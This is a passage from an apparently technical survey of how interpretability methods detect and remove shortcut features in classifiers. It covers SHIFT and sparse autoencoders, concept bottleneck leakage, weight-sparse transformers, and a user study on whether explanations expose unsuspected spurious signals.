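Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but the experiment can't show how well people do without it, because the researchers who judged the features had planted the gender shortcut themselves. Someone who didn't suspect gender beforehand would probably still have noticed it, since most of the 67 features were irrelevant to the profession and gender is a familiar category, so a subtler shortcut would be a harder test of the method.

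### Benchmarks and gendered words

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the ablation in Pythia-70M, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so ablation alone closed 86% of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given five passages and five words for each feature. After they refined the instructions, its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is moderate at best, and the model tended to miss features related to a concept.

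A faster version of the score uses gender labels instead of a judge to select the features. The two versions ranked autoencoders similarly, but the faster one measures only how cleanly an autoencoder isolates a shortcut that somebody has already labelled. *SAEBench* (2025), a wider set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes spurious correlation removal.

The biographies may be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that ten of the 55 ablated features were in the embedding, the model's first representation of each word, before it uses the context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on professions and 72.3% in the worst group, almost as good as ablating all 55.

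The post also tried a much simpler repair, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. A linear classifier trained on the remaining biased data scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, which matched the full SHIFT procedure but used no sparse features. With a different language model, a classifier that used only the embeddings scored 92.7%.

The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that the method is bad. In SHIFT's defense, a person can discover the reliance on gender by inspecting sparse features, but would have to suspect it already to think of deleting the pronouns. However, a list of the words with the largest weights in a simple classifier might have revealed the same problem, as LIME's explanations did for the religious texts. SHIFT would be more clearly useful for a shortcut that doesn't depend on particular words.

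Later work has made the repair faster but hasn't settled this question. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time in three language models, but it used the same biographies. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested more than one kind of bias in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating features chosen for their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise names. Features chosen by correlation worked better for bias about education, so a tester can't assume that one way of selecting features will work for every shortcut.

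### Searching an image network for shortcuts

Chen and colleagues claim to find shortcuts automatically, without human annotation. They trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers, which treat patches of a photo much as a language model treats words. Their search has three steps:

1. For a class such as "hummingbird", find the feature t that most influences the class score.
2. For every earlier feature s, calculate the weight from s to t, and count how often both are active in photos of the class.
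3. Flag the features with a high weight and a low count.

Chen and colleagues reason that a network shouldn't depend strongly on something that is usually missing from photos of the object. They call a feature "causal" if it is often present and has a high weight, and "non-discriminative" if it is often present but has a low weight. They took the photos of each class from three collections to reduce the influence of any one collection's quirks.

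The paper illustrates the search with two classes in a network trained on ImageNet. The search flagged graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and a bird feeder as one for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found. The agreement is encouraging, but two known examples can't show how often the search misses a shortcut or flags something harmless. People still have to look at the photos to name the flagged features.

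The rule has another weakness, which the paper's own argument brings out. Chen and colleagues warn that raw weights can be large between features that are rarely active together, because many features share the same activations. Such a weight is an artefact with little effect on the network. They correct for this by multiplying each weight by the share of inputs on which both features are active:

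corrected weight = raw weight × share of inputs with both active

The correction multiplies each raw weight by the share of inputs on which the two features coincide. A raw weight of 2 between features that coincide on 3% of inputs becomes 0.06, while a raw weight of 0.5 between features that coincide on 60% becomes 0.3. Because the search for shortcuts looks for features that rarely coincide, it may pick up artefacts if it uses raw weights and miss a rare but powerful shortcut if it uses corrected ones.

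Ablation experiments support using corrected weights to estimate how much a network depends on a feature. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues set the ten features with the highest corrected weights to their average values. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP, from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO and from 0.70 to 0.44 in a network trained with ImageNet labels. Ablating random features changed accuracy by at most 0.06, and choosing features by raw weight lowered accuracy less than choosing them by corrected weight. The experiments don't test whether the flagged features are shortcuts.

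### Ablation on Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier for Waterbirds, the composite pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final activations and sorted the training pictures by background. For each background, they found the transcoder features that contributed to the predictions. They kept the features that appeared for both backgrounds, assuming these represented the birds, and ablated those that appeared for only one.

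| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Top-k autoencoder (batch version) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE rewrites CLIP's final activations as a short list of concepts, and a person then removes the ones related to land, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder did 11 points better than SpLiCE on images of waterbirds on land, without anyone choosing concepts by hand.

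The table covers only two of the four groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. Accuracy on waterbirds on land would also rise if the ablation simply made "waterbird" a more likely output for every picture. Changing the constant term in the original classifier would have the same effect. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, adjusting that term until accuracy on landbirds falls from 0.98 to 0.95 would raise accuracy on waterbirds from 0.48 to about 0.64, which is 16 of the 23 points gained. The estimate is rough, and rounding in the published figures alone could move it to anywhere between about 0.58 and 0.70.

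Ablation can shift the output in this general way. Removing random features pushed the classifier strongly towards "landbird", which gave perfect accuracy on landbirds and only 0.22 on waterbirds. The plain sparse autoencoder gained just five points on waterbirds but also did slightly better on landbirds, which a general shift can't achieve. Accuracy on landbirds on water would help to separate the two explanations for the transcoder, because it would fall under a general shift towards "waterbird" and should rise if ablation removed the influence of the background.

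This repair can't find an unknown shortcut, because someone must suspect the background before sorting pictures by it. It also requires exceptions in the training data. If the researchers applied it to the 2016 photos, the snowy pile would contain only wolves and the other pile only huskies. A wolf's muzzle, like the snow, would matter in only one pile, so the method would ablate both.

### The flagging rule and the 2016 photos

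The search for shortcuts, unlike the repair, doesn't require anyone to suspect snow first, but it would still fail on the photos that Ribeiro and colleagues used for training. Suppose a network has separate features for snow, a muzzle and bared teeth, all with high weights towards "wolf". The table compares the ten wolf photos from 2016 with a hypothetical collection of varied wolf photos. All the percentages except the 100% for snow are invented.

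| Feature | Present in the ten training photos | Present in varied wolf photos | Result with training photos | Result with varied photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100% | 25% | causal | shortcut |
| Muzzle | 90% | 90% | causal | causal |
| Bared teeth | 10% | 5% | shortcut | shortcut |

On the training photos, the rule classifies snow as causal because every wolf appears with snow. Correcting this requires photos of wolves without snow, and a large collection of wolf photos from many places would probably include enough of them. Nobody would have to suspect snow beforehand, which is an advantage over a test with hand-picked photos of huskies in snow.

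But some shortcuts accompany an object almost everywhere. Most photos of wolves show a wild landscape, whoever took them, so the rule would treat a feature for wild landscapes as causal. It can also mistake a feature for bared teeth for a shortcut, because teeth are part of the animal but rarely visible. A person would have to check each flagged feature against the intended concept.

### Merged, absorbed and split features

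When wolves and snow always appear together, the sparsity penalty favours a merged feature, but all these methods assume that training gives snow its own. Suppose wolves lie along (1, 0) and snow along (0, 1), and a photo with both has the activations (1, 1). With two separate features, each has an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. With a single "wolf in snow" feature along (0.71, 0.71), the activation is 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

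Adding photos of snow without wolves doesn't necessarily fix this. Training can produce one feature for snow without a wolf and another for a wolf in snow. The encoder can read the first with the weights (−1, 1), which give 1 for snow alone and 0 for a wolf in snow. A person who looked at the photos that activate this feature would name it "snow", but it would be inactive on photos of wolves in snow. Ablating it would leave every wolf prediction unchanged, so a tester might conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on snow. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. *SAEBench* includes a test for it.

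With a longer list of features, training can also split a snow feature into several, such as snow on the ground, snow on branches and snow at dusk. Ablating one of them removes only part of the response to snow. Chen and colleagues found a related trade-off when they chose the size of their transcoder. More features gave a better reconstruction, but by Chen and colleagues' measure, the features responded to less consistent sets of images.

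One remedy is to test groups of features together, as SHIFT did by ablating 55 at once. It also helps to change the photos themselves, for example by pasting snow into a husky photo, because this test doesn't depend on how an autoencoder has divided up the activations.

### Different features from the same data

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce substantially different lists of features from the same activations. One list might contain a snow feature and another only a "wolf in snow" feature. Brzozowski and Chung measure how similar two lists are by matching each feature in one with the most similar direction in the other and averaging the similarities.

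They trace part of the problem to features whose encoder direction has little to do with their decoder direction. For a clean feature, the dot product of the two directions is about 1, as it was for snow, ears and a collar in the two-unit example. In ordinary autoencoders, many features have a dot product near 0. In one comparison, about 20% of the features were also dead, meaning no input activated them.

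Brzozowski and Chung's remedy forces the product to equal 1 for every feature throughout training. This nearly eliminated dead features and made separate runs agree more, though not completely. On the benchmark derived from SHIFT, it improved the scores for Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. For Gemma-2-2B, it did better than ordinary training when many features were active but slightly worse when few were. The correlation between the product and an automatic measure of interpretability was only 0.32, so a product of 1 doesn't guarantee that a feature is interpretable.

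A tester can also train several autoencoders and rely mostly on features that recur. But a recurring feature may still combine several variables, because the sparsity penalty can push every run towards the same merged feature. Finding the same features in different networks is harder. Dhimoila and colleagues report that training without paired inputs did not reliably match features between real networks, but pairing 1% of the data was enough to match them.

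### What the features leave out

The autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In Pythia-70M, the difference between the original activations and the reconstruction made up 1–15% of the original activations' variance. Marks and colleagues kept this difference in their calculations as a separate, unreadable part. When they removed it from the model's main stream of activations, the model did much worse on a grammar task, so even a small share of the variance can matter a great deal to the output.

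A shortcut could be in the remainder, especially if it is rare or leaves a faint trace, as JPEG compression does. Training a second autoencoder on more specialised data can recover some of the remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) did this for the biographies and reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy over SHIFT with a general autoencoder. The additional features also explained some of what the general autoencoder had missed.

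Even an accurate reconstruction need not make a classifier more robust. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, once with a network's own activations and once with sparse features. They then tested both on four other sets of images, including sketches and artistic renditions. They describe the sparse features as doing better, but their figures are mixed:

| Network | Sketches, own activations | Sketches, sparse features | Artistic renditions, own activations | Artistic renditions, sparse features |
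|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2% | 63.4% | 75.2% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | 53.5% | 53.8% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| ResNet | 28.8% | 25.4% | 27.3% | 23.2% |

Across the four sets and three networks, sparse features helped in five of twelve comparisons and hurt in seven. Dividing activations into readable parts is therefore not enough to remove shortcuts, and someone still has to choose which parts to ablate. These results aren't evidence against using sparse features to read a network.

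### Representations that a model can put into words

Some researchers have recently looked for internal variables that are easier to name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues study representations that a language model can express in words. They use the Jacobian lens, named after the table of derivatives showing how each output of a function changes with each input. Bownds (2026) writes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the causal effect of activations on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. The words that a representation makes more likely then suggest a name for it, so researchers rely less on finding a theme in a set of examples.

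Anthropic, where the team works, says these representations help produce the answers in some tasks. For example, once "France" is among them, Anthropic's model Claude can use that representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked these representations, Claude still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

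The same experiment shows that this method could miss shortcuts. Most of what the model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations, so a shortcut could easily operate outside them. The profession classifier, for example, got much of its information about gender from single words at the input, which needs no reasoning.

An image classifier has a much smaller vocabulary. If someone applied the same idea to the 2016 classifier, the only available names would be "wolf" and "husky", so a direction for snow would get the name "wolf".

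## Building networks whose variables have a meaning from the start

Attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders examine a network after training. An engineer can also restrict a network before training so that its internal variables stand for things people can name. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models whenever a mistake could seriously harm someone, as in medicine or decisions about bail.

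### Rudin's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation made afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, one could throw the model away and use the explanation.
2. Readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones.
3. In high-stakes decisions, a hidden flaw costs more than the extra work of building a readable model.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box (a model too complicated or secret to understand) if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

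Rudin's main example for the first premise is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history, since an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still name the wrong features.

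But an explanation can be incomplete without being false, so the first premise proves less than it seems to. The statement "Pasting snow into 50 husky photos changed 46 labels to 'wolf'" doesn't reproduce the classifier, but it is true and useful. Rudin also says nobody can trust explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time. That error rate is a serious problem for a prisoner who wants to know the reason for one score, because he can't tell whether his explanation is wrong. It matters much less to a tester who is counting results across many photos.

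The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, was no more accurate than three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would count as readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about neural networks.

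Photos are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin believes that image models can also be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy, though she admits that readability is much harder to define for images. The wolf classifier, for instance, used logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model, but its 200,704 inputs had no names.

### Concept bottleneck models

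Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a way to give the final formula inputs with names. They split the network into two parts:

ĉ = g(x), and then ŷ = f(ĉ), so that ŷ = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the image x into scores ĉ for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, predicts the class ŷ from these scores and nothing else. Training requires images with labels for every concept as well as for the class, and there are three ways to do it:

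- **Independent:** train g to predict the concept labels from images, and separately train f to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** train both parts together to minimise (class error) + λ · (concept error).

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The X-ray error is a root-mean-square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

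| Training | X-ray error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probes) |

The X-ray results support Rudin's second premise, but the bird results show a modest loss of accuracy. The last column also supports building the concepts in, because linear probes on the standard network's activations made almost three times as many mistakes about the concepts as the network that had them built in.

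A person can also overwrite a concept score, and f then recomputes the class. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by copying in the true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training worked best, because f had learned from true values. But in a jointly trained model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error, which suggests that the model's scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

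### Ears, muzzle and coat

Suppose the only concepts for the wolf classifier are ears, muzzle and coat, each 1 if wolf-like and 0 if husky-like, and f has learned

z = 2 · ears + 2 · muzzle + coat − 2.5

The output is "wolf" if z is above zero. Snow does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the output directly.

But g still receives the whole photo. In the 2016 training photos, every animal with wolf-like ears stands in snow, so g can learn to predict the ears from the snow, just as the original classifier learned to predict "wolf" from it. For a husky in snow, g might then output 0.9 for ears, 0.8 for muzzle and 0.7 for coat. That makes z = 1.6, a probability of 0.83 for "wolf", and the explanation would be that the animal has wolf-like ears and a wolf-like muzzle. This could mislead people more than a bare "wolf" would, because it sounds like a zoologist's reasoning.

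A person who looked at the dog and set the ears score to 0 would lower the probability to 0.45 and change the output to "husky". However, on held-out photos gathered like the training photos, all the concept scores would be correct, so nobody would have a reason to intervene. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) similarly argues that concept bottlenecks make it easier to see which concepts the final part uses, but leave shortcuts in the concept layer hidden.

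Koh and colleagues tested a problem similar to the snow one. They pasted birds onto a different kind of background for each species in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models' error was still about twice as high as on the ordinary bird photos.

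They attribute the improvement to species sharing features. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear on many backgrounds, and the background becomes a poor clue to wing colour. A classifier with only two classes doesn't get this protection if wolf-like ears appear only in snow. Adding photos of other animals with wolf-like ears, without snow, would help.

The low concept errors for birds are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers assigned concepts by species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network could therefore predict the wing colour correctly by recognising the crow from other features, even in a photo that doesn't show the wings.

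### When 0.7 means snow

Snow can also reach the output when g recognises the animal perfectly. Suppose g adds 0.1 to the ears score whenever there is snow, and f has learned z = 40 · (ears − muzzle) − 2:

| Photo | Ears score | Muzzle score | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 | wolf |
| Husky on grass | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2 | husky |
| Wolf on grass | 0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | husky |
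| Husky in snow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | wolf |

With a threshold of 0.5, every concept score is correct, yet the output depends entirely on snow. This is called leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. The weights of 40 and −40 would look odd to anyone reading this formula, but such a pattern would be easy to miss among 112 concepts, or if f had several layers.

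Joint training encourages leakage, because small changes to the concept scores can lower the class error while hardly affecting the concept error. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage also happens without joint training. They trained g to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no fours or fives. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concept values were "no" for every image, so they could not help f, but f was right 69% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary for that concept, and this distance also contains information about which other digit the image shows.

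Leaving out a relevant concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but g had labels for only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the missing third concept. Similarly, if ears, muzzle and coat weren't enough to tell wolves from huskies, training would reward a g whose scores for those features also encoded whether there was snow.

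Other researchers have found concept scores whose names don't match what they contain. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied attribution methods to bottleneck models and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Attribution maps can also misrepresent what a model uses, so this is weaker evidence than the digit experiment. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped to predict "male".

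### Leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the class:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here c is the true value of one concept, ĉ is its predicted score and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A similar score, ICL, measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do.

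Severe leakage can go undetected if only ordinary accuracy is measured. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify computer-generated pictures of shapes, both with 100% accuracy on concepts and classes. When they fed the true concept values into the final part of each model, one was as accurate as a final part trained on true values, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Both leakage scores distinguished the two models.

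But neither score would detect the snow in the wolf table, because they measure additional information about the class and the listed concepts, and snow is neither. The true ear shape already determines the class, so I(c, y)/H(y) is 1 and CTL can't rise above zero. The ears and muzzle always agree, so ICL is zero too.

A low score can also mean that a model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

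### Rounding, penalties and useful leaks

The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the wolf table, the rounded ears and muzzle scores are always equal, so the leak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on two artificial datasets whose concepts were useless for the task. Accuracy was high without rounding and fell to about 50% with it, as it should.

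Rounding is only a partial solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about a digit. Rounding also doesn't help when g predicts the ears from the snow. It turns a score of 0.9 into 1, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

A larger λ reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero, and at high values of λ some models learned the classes poorly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information, and proposes penalizing that information.

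Another approach is to include suspected shortcuts in the list of concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people or a language model review the concepts a classifier uses on Waterbirds and other data, and flag the spurious ones for removal. If snow were on the list, its weight in f would be visible, but a person or program would have to add it first.

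*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a leak-free model identified species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. Its training penalized wrong species predictions when all the named concepts were set to their true values, which kept a person's corrections to those concepts effective. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two separate runs of the leak-free model shared (4.5).

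This is a good argument for anyone who mainly needs accuracy and the ability to correct the model. It also counts against Rudin's second premise when the list of concepts is incomplete. It is much less reassuring about shortcuts, because any of the 500 unnamed units could encode the presence of snow. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concern about shortcuts is legitimate but treats it as a problem with neural networks in general and doesn't try to answer it.

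### Concept whitening and prototypes

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) introduces a network module that gives some of a layer's units a chosen meaning. The module first makes the layer's units uncorrelated with one another. It then rotates the activations so that one chosen unit responds most strongly to example photos of snow, another to photos of ears, and so on. The remaining units stay unnamed, and the network can use both named and unnamed units to predict the class.

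Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether the named units contained only their own concepts. They trained a network to tell whether a digit was below 4, and aligned two units with "is a 1" and "is a 2". The units passed the original paper's purity tests, but the researchers could still predict any of the three concepts ("is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3") from any unit. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its correlation with a² is zero, even though a determines a². The purity tests also reduce each unit's grid of activations to a single number, while the later layers receive the whole grid.

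Prototype networks don't need named concepts. They compare patches of a new photo with example patches learned from the training photos, and add up the similarities for each class. The explanation is a pair of patches that the network scores as similar. If the example patch for "wolf" shows a paw in snow, the reader still has to guess whether the match depends on the paw or the snow. The patches that LIME marks have the same problem.

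### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also make a network easier to read without choosing concepts for it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Having so few connections makes it hard to spread a computation across many units, which discourages superposition during training. Sparse autoencoders instead try to undo superposition after training.

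The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

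The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units, or points where the network reads or writes information) and 9 connections. One unit detects both single and double quotation marks. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention then carries the type of the opening mark to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues put their explanation of a circuit for closing brackets to a more demanding test by using it to predict an unfamiliar error. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction supports the explanation much more strongly than plausibility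 alone would.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units.

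The OpenAI researchers don't expect anyone to train leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark variable in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. Changing a different variable in a second test had a weaker effect. Work on more efficient ways to find circuits continues, for example in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which cites the OpenAI paper.

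In these experiments, the researchers chose a task and then looked for its circuit. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut would have to start from the connections instead. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so Gao and colleagues think a reader could trace it without knowing the task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and further components that the simplified account leaves out add 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing what to look for.

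## Whether explanations expose a shortcut nobody suspected

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow before they trained their wolf classifier, because they had picked the photos. They didn't tell the 27 students about it, but the students saw two photos that the classifier had mislabelled, which gave them a clue. The experiment therefore left open whether someone who hadn't been warned or seen such mistakes would have found the snow.

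Adebayo and colleagues tried to answer this question in the 2022 study that introduced the spurious score. In their example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The researchers added the tag, stripes or background blur to one class in each of three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. According to the spurious score, some trained networks relied on an added signal, while others, the normal networks, relied on none.

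They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution maps, which they made with plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of an image with random noise added. The second was TCAV, which tests whether a class score depends on a chosen concept. The third was influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on the network's loss for a test image.

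To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They applied it in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes a shortcut network's map for an image with the signal and compares it with the signal's true location. High values are good.
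- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a shortcut network and a normal one for an image without the signal. High values are bad, because nothing in the shortcut network's map would alert the engineer.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the signal. High values are bad, because a normal network then looks as if it used the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the signal's location.

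The table gives the range over the four attribution methods for the bone-age X-rays.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (against the shortcut network's map) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| False alarm (against the signal's location) | 0.46–0.61 | not given |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the network ignored it. For the dog photos there was hardly any difference, with plain gradients matching the tag's location at 0.71 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 in networks that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores but also the worst false alarms, which fits its tendency to outline sharp edges.

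Blur was much harder. No method scored above 0.35 for it on any of the three datasets, so the maps are little help even to someone who already suspects the background.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Their cause-for-concern scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the maps of ordinary X-rays did differ between the two kinds of network. But the engineer has only one network and no maps from a normal one for comparison. The maps of two normal networks with different starting weights might also differ that much. A simpler and more convincing argument is that no map can highlight a tag in an X-ray that doesn't have one.

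### Concepts and influential training examples

For TCAV, a radiologist marked six regions of the hand that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. With only these anatomical concepts, TCAV showed no significant difference between the shortcut networks and the normal ones. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV distinguished the two kinds of network, but it failed for blur. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the maps did, but an engineer has to think of the tag before she can collect examples of it.

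ACE, an extension of TCAV, tries to remove that requirement by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones into concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They checked only the segments, however, and the full procedure might still find the tag, since a few dozen isolated tags could form a group of their own.

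Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training example counted for more:

influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a test image with a tag, the shortcut networks had more tagged images at the top of the ranking. To find the shortcut, the engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top examples had in common. If she checked only whether the most influential examples belonged to the test image's own class, as they usually should in a good network, the result could reassure her, because the shortcut raised the share that did.

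### The study with 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model, though only 51 called themselves researchers or practitioners. The team randomly chose which participants to warn explicitly about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

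| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV users rejected the shortcut network, and only when they had been warned. The paper concludes that none of the methods works when users don't know the signal.

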